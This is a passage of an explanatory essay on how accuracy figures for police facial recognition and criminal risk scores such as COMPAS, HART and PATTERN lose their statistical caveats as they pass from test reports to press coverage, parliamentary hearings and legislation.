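# How accuracy figures lose their caveats between evaluation and legislation

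## What an accuracy figure measures and what it leaves out

An accuracy figure is a single number for how often an AI system gets its task right. Evaluators run the system on cases whose true answers they know and count the errors. The count depends on the people in the test, how strictly the operator has set the system, and how many real cases there were to find. A caveat is any information of this kind that a reader needs to interpret the figure correctly. Legislators receive accuracy figures for facial recognition, the risk scores that judges consult about defendants, and the most capable general-purpose AI models, often without the caveats.

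Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, found that 81 percent of the matches from the London police's face-scanning cameras were wrong or unverified. The force put the error rate for the same cameras at 0.1 percent. According to the technology news site Verdict, the figures differed because the police divided by everyone whose face the cameras scanned, while the researchers divided only by the number of matches.

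### One crowd of 100,000

Suppose a police camera scans 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on a watchlist. The software compares each face with the photos on the list and gives each comparison a similarity score. Officers get an alert if a score reaches a set level, called the threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the system catches. At 90 percent, it catches 18 of the 20 people on the list. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. At 0.1 percent, it flags about 100 of the 99,980 people who are not on the list. The officers therefore receive about 118 alerts, of which 18 are correct. The system's precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct, is about 15 percent.

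Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of all decisions that were correct. The system correctly flagged 18 people and correctly let about 99,880 pass, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. A system that never raised an alert would score higher, at 99.98 percent, because it would be wrong only about the 20 people it should have caught and right about the other 99,980.

Biometric testers report false positives separately from false negatives, which are real matches that the software misses. Romine explained accuracy in terms of both in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, his 2020 testimony to Congress for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, also asks for two measures in its *Terminology*.

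Once a camera is in ordinary use, the police can count their alerts and check which were wrong, but they do not know who on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, a force can measure the true positive rate only by placing known people, such as its own staff, in the crowd. A figure from everyday deployments therefore accounts for wrong alerts but not for people the system missed.

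### What moves the numbers

The table keeps the crowd at 100,000 and changes one thing at a time.

| | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, 20 people on the watchlist | 18 | about 100 | 15% | 99.9% |
| 2,000 people on the watchlist | 1,800 | 98 | 95% | 99.7% |
| Starting case with a lower threshold | about 20 | about 1,000 | 2% | 99.0% |
| Starting case with no alerts at all | 0 | 0 | none | 99.98% |

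The base rate is the share of real cases among everyone who passes the camera. It is 0.02 percent in the starting case. With 2,000 watchlisted people in the same crowd it is 2 percent, and precision rises from 15 to 95 percent although neither the software nor its settings have changed. Accuracy meanwhile falls a little, because the system now misses 200 people instead of two. The arithmetic behind precision is short:

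right alerts ÷ wrong alerts = (cases ÷ non-cases) × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

In the starting case, this is (20 ÷ 99,980) × 900, or about 18 right alerts for every 100 wrong ones. Laboratory tests of the software can measure the 900, but not the ratio of cases to non-cases, which depends on the street where the software is used.

A very low false positive rate can make up for a low base rate. In a 2026 briefing, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, put the Metropolitan Police's false positive rate for 2024–25 at 0.0003 percent. At that rate, the starting case would yield 18 correct alerts and, on average, 0.3 false ones, a precision of 98 percent.

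Lowering the threshold lets weaker matches through. In the table, it raises the true positive rate from 90 to 98 percent and the false positive rate from 0.1 to 1 percent. The system catches one or two more people, and officers get 900 more wrong alerts. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a National Physical Laboratory report, measured the same trade-off on real British streets. For the test, 405 extras and police cadets walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff. NEC software then compared the footage with about 178,000 custody photos at five thresholds. At 0.64, the software recognized participants on 79 percent of their passes and matched nobody falsely. At 0.56, it recognized them on 94 percent, with a false positive rate of 1.15 percent.

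Facial recognition products do not share a common scale for thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a true positive rate of 89 percent at a threshold of 55, and Mansfield reported the same rate for NEC's software at 0.6. A law that set the threshold at 0.6 would suit NEC's software but would let almost any match through on Corsight's.

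The size of the watchlist matters too, since every extra photo is another chance of a false match. Mansfield's headline false positive rate was about 1 in 6,000, for a threshold of 0.6 and a list of 10,000 photos. In the test itself, the software made 12 false matches in 4,000 passes against the full set of photos, a rate of 0.30 percent. Mansfield divided that rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for the shorter list. For a list of 1,000 photos, the same 12 errors would give an estimate of 1 in 60,000.

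All these rates are averages over a crowd. In the starting case, if 10,000 of the 100,000 people belong to a group with a false positive rate of 0.55 percent, and the rate for everyone else is 0.05 percent, the group gets 55 wrong alerts and the other 90,000 people get 45. The overall rate is still 0.1 percent, but a tenth of the crowd gets more than half the wrong alerts, and each member of the group faces eleven times the risk of other passers-by. Only a subgroup error, which is the error rate for one group alone, would show this difference.

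Real gaps can be much wider than elevenfold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example in which a single threshold produces a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. Part of that gap comes from the test database, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, and NIST cautions against applying the ratios to other databases. Operators usually cannot set a fairer threshold for each group, because the software cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photo.

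### Rankings and probabilities

Evaluators of risk scores often report another number, the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* describes this curve as an accepted way to compare detection systems without choosing a threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

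The two threshold settings in the table are two points on one such curve. Straight lines from them to the corners of the plot enclose an area of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Yet 85 percent of the alerts are wrong at the stricter setting, and 98 percent at the looser one. The AUC doesn't include a threshold or a base rate, so nobody can work out from it how many people a system will flag, or how many of them wrongly.

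Calibration matters when people read scores as probabilities. A risk score is calibrated if, among defendants with a stated 60 percent risk of reoffending, about 60 percent do reoffend. A tool can rank defendants well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score were halved, the defendants would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change, but about 60 percent of those now labeled "30 percent" would still reoffend. Conversely, a tool that gave every defendant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank them, so its AUC would be 0.5.

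NIST warns that face-matching scores are not probabilities. A threshold of 0.6 does not mean that officers act once a match is 60 percent likely to be correct, but POST calls it an "accuracy threshold", which an MP could easily take to mean that.

### What a handful of errors can show

Test reports often state that the differences between groups were "not statistically significant". By convention, this means that if the groups were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 5 percent of the time. The groups may still differ, because a small test can miss a large difference. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists.

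Suppose that in the same crowd, a group making up a tenth of the people has double the false positive rate of everyone else, and the trial produces ten wrong alerts. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level will find a significant imbalance only if at least four of the ten fall on the group, which happens about 9 percent of the time with a doubled rate. So about nine trials in ten would end with "no statistically significant difference", even though the system flags innocent members of the group twice as often. With 100 wrong alerts, the test would detect the imbalance about 75 percent of the time.

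At the settings behind Mansfield's headline figures, the software falsely matched seven people. Four were Asian, three were Black and none were white, though white participants made 45 percent of the passes. Mansfield judged the imbalance not statistically significant, and under his criteria a system is equitable if the difference between groups is not significant. A smaller test makes that standard easier to meet because it is less likely to detect a real difference.

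The verdict on the seven was also uncertain. If everyone had run the same risk, the chance that none of them would be white was 0.55 to the seventh power, or about 1.5 percent. That comparison was chosen after seeing the result, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but it does suggest that another reasonable test could have reversed the verdict. At the loosest threshold, where there were more errors, the software falsely matched 22 Black participants, eight Asian and three white, and Mansfield found a significant difference. His better argument for the stricter setting is that, with a watchlist of normal size, false alerts at 0.6 are so rare that few people of any group would ever face one. The National Physical Laboratory relied on even fewer errors in 2026, when it called Corsight's software equitable at a threshold of 55 after false alerts for three people.

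*Biometric Testing Best Practices* gives two rules of thumb for such cases, and both appear in the 2006 edition of the international testing standard, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1:2006* (2006). Under the Rule of 3, a test with no errors in N trials shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 divided by N. So 300 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of 1 percent. Under the Rule of 30, a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90 percent confidence that the true rate lies within 30 percent of the observed one. Mansfield recorded 12 errors, from seven people. Both rules overstate how much a test shows, because they assume independent trials, and ten passes by each of 100 people provide less information than one pass by each of 1,000.

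The same difficulty arises outside policing. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' health risks, rated 12 of its 15 tested comparisons as too weak to detect the gaps it had observed. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how lopsided the outcomes in a group of a given size must be for a test to detect inequality. For a group of a few people, even the widest possible gap may not be enough. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a group as "unresolved" and publishing its size, the confidence intervals and the smallest difference the test could have detected. "Unresolved" is a more accurate description than "equitable" when the result depends on seven people. If harm is suspected in so small a group, the paper advises examining other evidence, such as the features the system uses and how its operators behave.

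### From test report to statute

An accuracy figure usually passes from a test report to an official summary, then to a press release, a briefing for legislators and a speech, and sometimes into a statute. Many figures skip a stage. Different people write these texts, which mostly get shorter at each stage.

In his test, Mansfield found no significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but a significant one in false positives at lower thresholds. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, kept part of this condition, stating that there were "settings our algorithm can be operated at" without statistically significant differences. POST's briefing for MPs then reported "no difference in performance between different population groups", without mentioning the threshold or statistical significance. This claim was also wrong about age, since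 the software had recognized participants under 21 significantly less often than older ones, partly because most of the youngest came on the most crowded day.

A summary can also give a number for one result and describe another only in words. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software behind Britain's national police database stated that searches found the right person over 99 percent of the time if that person's photo was in the database. It gave no figure for subgroup errors, stating only that the software was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

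Critics of a system also drop caveats. In Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*, the British MP David Davis said that facial recognition "was wrong four out of five times". He left out that the figure was a share of alerts, not of faces scanned, and that it counted unverified matches as errors.

Legislators still have good reasons to want a headline number. They may have only a few minutes for a subject that takes up 28 pages in Mansfield's report. A law also needs a criterion that a tester can check and a court can enforce, and "reasonably accurate" is not one. The College of Policing suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 for most uses of live facial recognition. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software in 2026, it applied that limit to the worst-affected demographic group, and the software failed at a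 threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000 photos. A single number was enough in this case because it applied to a specific kind of error and the laboratory checked it for each demographic group.

The conditions behind an accuracy figure can be stated briefly. Romine told Congress in one sentence that the best algorithms failed in about a quarter of one percent of searches, that the photos were FBI mugshots, and that the typical failures involved injured faces and old pictures. Mansfield told a committee of MPs, also in one sentence, that bias against Black people appeared at low thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

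However, a testable limit requires a large test. By the Rule of 30, estimating a false positive rate of 0.1 percent takes about 30,000 independent trials, and about another 30,000 for each group that the limit protects. The limit also doesn't determine precision, the share of alerts that are correct. In a crowd of 100,000, a system with a false positive rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 raises about 100 wrong alerts, whether it finds 18 wanted people that day or none.

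## Risk scores in courts, parliaments and the First Step Act, 2012 to 2026

Police officers can often check a face match on the spot by asking for the person's name. A forecast that a defendant will commit another crime takes years to check. Evaluators usually count new arrests, because they have no record of crimes that police never traced to anyone. An accuracy figure for a risk score therefore needs two more caveats, on how long the evaluators waited and what they counted as reoffending.

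### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS is a risk assessment that Northpointe, now equivant, sells to American courts, prisons and probation departments. It gives each defendant scores from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

In a 2009 study, Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.68 for COMPAS, meaning it would score a reoffender above a non-reoffender about 68 times in 100. The company cited a rule of thumb by which 0.70 or more is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate, so COMPAS fell just short of satisfactory. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to researchers who had matched COMPAS's accuracy with a two-question scale, the company, by then called equivant, wrote that COMPAS met an "increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70".

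Agencies that bought risk-scoring tools published few evaluations of their own. According to *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica article that made COMPAS widely known, New York State used the tool for more than ten years before publishing a full evaluation in 2012. The state put the tool's accuracy at 71 percent and did not examine racial differences.

ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, ran its own test using the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. Its reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They could follow 7,214 people for long enough to calculate error rates. The table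 gives their results, along with base rates, accuracy and the shares labeled medium or high, which are calculated from their counts.

| | All 7,214 defendants | 3,696 Black defendants | 2,454 white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 45% | 51% | 39% |
| Labeled medium or high | 46% | 59% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 64% | 67% |
| Precision | 61% | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 45% | 23% |
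| False negative rate (reoffenders labeled low) | 37% | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica wrote that the score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time". That figure is the precision; 65 percent of all predictions were correct. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly 63.6 percent of the time, a measure close to the AUC, and called this "predictive accuracy" too. The three numbers are close enough that a reader could easily confuse them.

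*Machine Bias* described COMPAS as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" and cited the 61 percent as evidence. This comparison made the tool look weaker than it was, because labeling defendants by coin toss would give a precision of 45 percent, the base rate, rather than 50.

An error in the data had the opposite effect. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected this, and the base rate of reoffending fell from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed. If they had stayed exactly the same, precision would have fallen from 61 to about 52 percent, and COMPAS would have been right about 66 percent of the time. At the corrected base rate, labeling every defendant "low" would have been right 64 percent of the time.

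### Two answers to the charge of bias

The racial gap in false positives drew the most attention. Among defendants whom the police did not arrest again, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. In the table, 63 percent of Black defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended, compared with 59 percent of white defendants with that label, so the label overstated risk slightly less for Black defendants. Readers could conclude the opposite from ProPublica's summary of the gap, that Black defendants "were often predicted to be at a higher risk" than they really were.

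Northpointe, now equivant, built its defense on that comparison. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. It claimed that its scores had "accuracy equity", meaning they rank defendants about equally well within each race, and "predictive parity", meaning a higher-risk label is about equally likely to be right for each race. ProPublica's own data largely supported both claims. The ranking measure was 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for Black defendants, and the share of higher-risk labels that proved right differed by four percentage points.

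ProPublica's reporters did not dispute that the labels served judges about equally well for both groups, but in their reply to the company they argued that the picture changed "from the perspective of the defendants", especially those whom the tool had wrongly classified. Judges need to know how likely a person with a given label is to reoffend (precision), while defendants who will not reoffend are concerned with their chance of getting the label anyway (the false positive rate).

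The size of the gap also depended on the threshold. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be labeled future reoffenders, instead of about twice as likely. ProPublica's AUCs also varied with the group of defendants it analyzed, and Northpointe complained about this. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica acknowledged the difference but explained that one of its methods could include people with shorter follow-up and the other could not.

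By Northpointe's own standard, the labels worked less evenly for men and women. Among people with a high score, about 61 percent of men reoffended within two years, compared with 48 percent of women. The company sold a separate scale for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge there who read "high risk" the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the danger from women.

### Why the error rates could not all be equal

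The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the two sides' demands conflict whenever two groups have different base rates. Her equation rearranges the arithmetic for precision in the camera example.

Let p be the base rate, PPV the precision, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pN of them as high risk. For every correct label, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong labels. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

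FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60 percent and misses 35 percent of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool correctly labels 325 of them high risk and wrongly labels about 217 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 43 percent. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The tool correctly labels 260 of them and wrongly labels about 173 of the other 600, a false positive rate of 29 percent. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are much more likely to receive it in the first.

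By the same calculation, if COMPAS had matched its overall precision and false negative rate in both racial groups in Broward, its false positive rates would have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The actual rates were 45 and 23 percent. The difference in base rates alone would therefore have produced most of the gap. The rest arose because the tool missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

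A county could have equalized the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants. Black defendants labeled high-risk would then have been more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label, and more Black reoffenders would have been labeled "low". Whether that would be fairer is a moral and legal question that more accurate measurement would not settle.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a broader result, which applies even without a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three requirements together: scores are calibrated in each group, non-reoffenders have the same average score x in both groups, and reoffenders have the same average score y in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which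 rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy this equation for two different base rates only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

These proofs take the base rates as given, and the base rates in Broward County were arrest rates. If the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and some of the labels counted as correct predicted an arrest more than a crime. Equal precision is then a weaker defense of a tool, because the records used to check the labels share the bias that critics suspect. The size of this effect is unknown because the Broward data contain no measure of offending apart from arrests.

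A legislator who asked for one number on COMPAS could truthfully have been told either that it was equally reliable for both races or that it produced twice as many false alarms for Black defendants. To understand the dispute, the legislator would have needed the base rate, false positive rate and false negative rate for each group, six numbers in all.

### Five warnings in Wisconsin

Seven weeks after *Machine Bias* appeared, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and his COMPAS scores were high. He argued that the judge had violated his right to due process by consulting a score whose formula was secret. The court upheld his sentence, but it required a written warning in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. Judges read these background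 reports before they pass sentence. The warning has to cover five points:

- The developer has treated the formula as a trade secret, so the report cannot explain how COMPAS weighs each factor.
- The scores rest on group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
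- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Its developers did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

The court also told judges not to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and to state what other reasons supported a sentence.

These caveats matter, especially the one about the missing Wisconsin study, but none includes a number. A judge learns that studies have "raised questions" about race, but not that the false positive rates in one county were 45 and 23 percent, or that the precision was nearly equal. The judge also doesn't learn what share of defendants labeled high-risk reoffend, a basic fact needed to interpret the label. The court reasoned that Loomis could "review and challenge the resulting risk scores" even if he could not examine the formula. He could correct a wrong answer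 in the questionnaire, but without error rates he had little basis for arguing how much weight a correctly calculated score deserved.

There is little evidence on whether judges heeded the warnings. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Wisconsin sentences before and after the ruling. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that the warnings would do little, because they did not tell judges how strong the criticisms were and most judges could not evaluate the tool themselves. The rule about stating other reasons does not provide a good test either. Loomis's trial judge mentioned the COMPAS score at sentencing and later explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, but such a statement does not show whether the score influenced him.

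### Where Durham's 98 and 88 percent came from

In May 2017, the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that police in Durham, in the north of England, were about to use an AI system, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), when making decisions about people they had arrested. According to the article, low-risk forecasts "turned out to be accurate 98% of the time" and high-risk forecasts 88 percent of the time.

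Both numbers come from a University of Cambridge master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016). Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 occasions in 2013 when Durham police took someone into custody. The model consists of 509 decision trees, built from about 104,000 earlier custody records, and each tree votes on the outcome. "High risk" is a forecast that the person will commit a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, within two years. "Moderate risk" is a forecast that they will commit only a less serious offence in that time, and "low risk" that they will commit no offence. Urwin compared each forecast with the police records for the following two years.

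| HART's forecast | No offence | Less serious offence | Serious offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | **79%** | 19% | 2% |
| Moderate | 27% | **64%** | 10% |
| High | 12% | 54% | **34%** |
| All custody events | 40% | 48% | 12% |

The bold figures are the correct forecasts; rounding makes one row add up to 101 percent. HART's low-risk forecasts were right 79 percent of the time, and its high-risk forecasts 34 percent. The BBC's 98 percent is the share of low-risk forecasts after which the person did not commit a *serious* offence. A forecast of no crime therefore counts as a success even if the suspect then committed a burglary. The 88 percent is the share of high-risk forecasts after which the person committed an offence of any kind, so a forecast of serious violence counts as correct even if the person only shoplifted.

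The base rates make the figures even less impressive. Only 12 percent of the custody events preceded a serious offence, so an officer who called every suspect low risk would have scored 88 percent on the measure on which HART scored 98. Since 60 percent of the events preceded a new offence of any kind, calling every suspect high risk would have scored 60 percent on the measure on which HART scored 88. HART did better in both cases, but by much less than a reader of the BBC's article would have thought.

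HART's share of dangerous errors was small, but it still failed to flag nearly half of the cases that led to a serious offence as high risk. Of about 1,765 events that preceded a serious offence, it had forecast 931 (53 percent) as high risk, 726 as moderate and 108 as low. The high-risk share had been 73 percent in the data that Barnes, a Cambridge criminologist, used to build the model. Urwin reported the drop and called it undesirable. The share of low-risk forecasts that preceded a serious offence was 2.4 percent in both sets of data, so the public heard about one of the few results that had held up on new cases.

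Urwin's thesis contains the full table, and she states in her abstract that the error in question is a low-risk forecast for someone who turns out to be high risk. But she then concludes that the force could be "98% sure the worst-case scenario will not happen" if officers followed HART, which is easy to shorten to "98 percent accurate". The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* presented the number better, giving an overall accuracy of about 63 percent and quoting Barnes saying that HART was 98 percent accurate at avoiding the most dangerous kind of error.

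The BBC's version spread more widely. *Using AI to Predict Criminal Offending*, by the Oxford ethicists Pugh and Douglas, repeated both percentages and attributed them to media reports. The Week's *Durham police to use AI for custody decisions* reported the 88 per cent figure as an "89 per cent success rate in identifying suspects who are likely to offend". That wording describes a true positive rate, which the original figure did not measure.

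Even Urwin's correct figures came with a caveat about what counted as an offence. She examined three of the 108 cases in which HART had forecast low risk but the records showed a serious offence. In two, the police had arrested the person but taken no further action, and in the third a court had found the suspect not guilty. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happened, but they show that the outcome was not always a proven crime. HART's data also came only from Durham's records and did not cover offences elsewhere.

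### What the House of Commons heard

Durham's tool, HART, came before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee during its inquiry into algorithms in decision-making. In *Written evidence*, from April 2017, Oswald and Urwin told the committee that HART was deliberately designed to overestimate risk to avoid low-risk forecasts for dangerous people. This caveat is important, but the submission contained no accuracy figure for it to explain. They also proposed a checklist for police forces, which included whether "the percentage of false positives/negatives" could be justified, but did not give the percentages for HART.

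They did explain why such percentages are hard to obtain once a tool is in use. If officers always act on the higher of two risk assessments and a court then imprisons the suspect, nobody can learn whether that person would have reoffended. Urwin had tested HART before it could influence any decisions, so this problem affected her data less than it would affect later figures.

Urwin appeared before the committee in December 2017 as Durham's head of criminal justice. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she told MPs that the model had "been independently validated" and that the results were public. She gave no percentage, and the MPs did not ask for one. The validation used independent data, which the model had not learned from, but the evaluator was not independent. Urwin held a senior post in the force that used HART, and Barnes, who built it, supervised her thesis. In 2018 they co-wrote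 a journal article on the tool, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, with Oswald and Grace.

The committee's chair asked whether people whom the police had diverted from prosecution turned out to be "very risky". Urwin answered that a trial of the diversion program, called Checkpoint, was still running and looked positive. Her thesis contained a figure more relevant to his question than the 98 percent, which was about suspects with low-risk forecasts. Checkpoint was for suspects with moderate-risk forecasts, and about 10 percent of those forecasts had preceded a serious offence. The share among participants may well have been lower, because officers considered other factors before they offered anyone a place.

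Kate Bowers, a professor of crime science, gave the only accuracy percentage in that part of the hearing when she said that officers had been about 20 percent accurate at naming short-term crime hotspots. When the MP Carol Monaghan asked how accurate the algorithms were, Bowers had no figure. A comparison of HART with human judgment came much later, in January 2022, when Thompson's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* reported that HART had done slightly better overall than custody sergeants. Durham police had already used it on more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*.

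MPs were more interested in COMPAS. Bill Grant told the witnesses that it had selected Black people twice as often as white people. COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. The rate for Black defendants was double only among those who did not reoffend. Clive Lewis was more accurate when he said that COMPAS *incorrectly* showed Black defendants as high risk twice as often. Neither witness mentioned base rates or the developer's reply.

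The UK parliamentary committee's 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, repeated a statement from the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, that risk scores in some US states "inaccurately classified black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate" of white defendants. The report left out that the figures came from one county, that they depended on counting medium scores as predictions of crime, and that the tool had missed white reoffenders far more often than Black ones. It described HART's 34 inputs and the size of its training data but gave no measure of its accuracy. The force had also sent a separate submission, which the committee cited on other points.

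The misleading figures of 98 and 88 percent do not appear in the hearing, in Oswald and Urwin's evidence or in that account of HART. The MPs did not get the correct figures either, although these had been available for a year.

### PATTERN and a legal duty to validate

The First Step Act of December 2018 required the US Justice Department to build and test a risk assessment system for federal prisoners, which is called PATTERN. Prisoners can earn up to 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days they spend in approved programs. Those whom PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can earn another five days.

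The Act requires the department to review and validate the system every year and publish the result. The review must also compare reoffending rates among similarly classified prisoners from different demographic groups, to find unwarranted disparities. This comparison tests calibration, the kind of equality that Northpointe's defenders had stressed, rather than the false positive rates at the center of ProPublica's criticism. The attorney general must also report to Congress on how the law is working.

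The Department of Justice presented PATTERN in July 2019, in *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019), with AUCs close to 0.8. Later reviews by the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, found somewhat lower values. Its *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported AUCs from 0.75 to 0.79. Its fourth review, *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covered 40,293 people who left federal prisons in the year to September 2019 and reported AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776. These were still higher than the AUCs in Northpointe's own study of COMPAS, though the two studies covered different populations and outcomes.

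PATTERN consists of four instruments, which forecast any reoffending and violent reoffending separately for men and women. This avoided the Broward problem of using one scale for both sexes, but the four instruments forecast events with very different base rates. Within three years, 46.8 percent of the men were rearrested for any offense, and only 5.5 percent of the women were rearrested for a violent offense.

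The four instruments have similar AUCs, but their precision differs widely because some of the outcomes they forecast are much rarer than others. At a plausible threshold, an instrument with an AUC of about 0.75 might catch 60 percent of reoffenders and wrongly flag 25 percent of everyone else. About 68 percent of its flags would be right if it forecast any reoffending by men, but only about 12 percent if it forecast violence by women. A member of Congress who heard that all four instruments had AUCs of around 0.75 would have had no reason to suspect this difference.

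The first mandatory validation of PATTERN, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), documented discrepancies in how the department had scored, coded and specified the tool's items. By then, the Bureau of Prisons had already begun to assess everyone in its custody. The bureau corrected typing errors in its scoring forms, but the department postponed new weights for the items until it had consulted its advisers. The department formally adopted a rebuilt tool, version 1.3, in April 2022, 15 months after the review was published.

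The reviewers also kept reporting racial differences. On the instruments for general reoffending, Black, Hispanic and Asian people of both sexes reoffended less often than white people with the same score, so PATTERN overestimated their risk relative to that of white people. On the instruments for violence, earlier reviews had found underestimates for some minority groups. The results for general reoffending are the opposite of those in Broward County, where Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label. Newspapers and politicians have called both tools biased against Black people, but the charge against PATTERN is that the same score corresponds to different reoffending rates for different races.

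The institute wrote that version 1.3 "neither exacerbated nor solved" the problem, which it also found in the data from the original version. In April 2022 the attorney general changed the thresholds for the risk categories on the general instruments, which reduced the tool's racial impact. The AUC does not depend on these thresholds, so it could not have shown either the problem or the improvement.

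On balance, the law kept important caveats in public view. The department's reviewers published its scoring errors, and the fourth review mentions the racial differences on its first page of findings. Nobody had to get the data through a records request, as ProPublica did in Florida, or find them in a student's thesis. But the review's executive summary calls PATTERN "a strong and valid predictor" and gives its AUC to three decimal places, while describing only the direction of the racial differences. A legislator who read only the summary could not tell whether the tool overestimated a Black prisoner's risk by one percentage point or ten, or how many people missed out on extra credits as a result.

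The reviews also tested something slightly different from the tool in use. The people in the fourth review had left prison before the bureau began scoring everyone with PATTERN, so the researchers calculated their scores afterward from old files. The results show how well the formula predicts when it is applied consistently, but not how often prison staff get a score wrong. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2023) described their study, *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment*, as the first external validation of PATTERN. Labrecque and Hester had not developed the tool, but they were the consultants the department paid to review it.

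PATTERN's figures, like Broward's, are based on arrests, but they also include returns to federal custody. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reoffending by new convictions instead. The institute thinks this might reduce some of the racial differences, but in 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready. Fewer people are convicted than arrested, so the change would lower the base rates, and new precision figures would not be comparable with earlier ones.

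## Two error rates from the same London cameras, 2016 to 2026

Police put the error rate of London's face-scanning cameras at 0.1 percent and critics put it at 81 percent because they divided by different totals. The precision of a risk score also changes when the definition of reoffending changes.

### Forty-two matches in six trials

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and early 2019. Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, observed the last six trials, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. The software raised 46 alerts in those six trials. The researchers set aside three that came before officers were in place to respond and one that repeated an earlier match, leaving 42.

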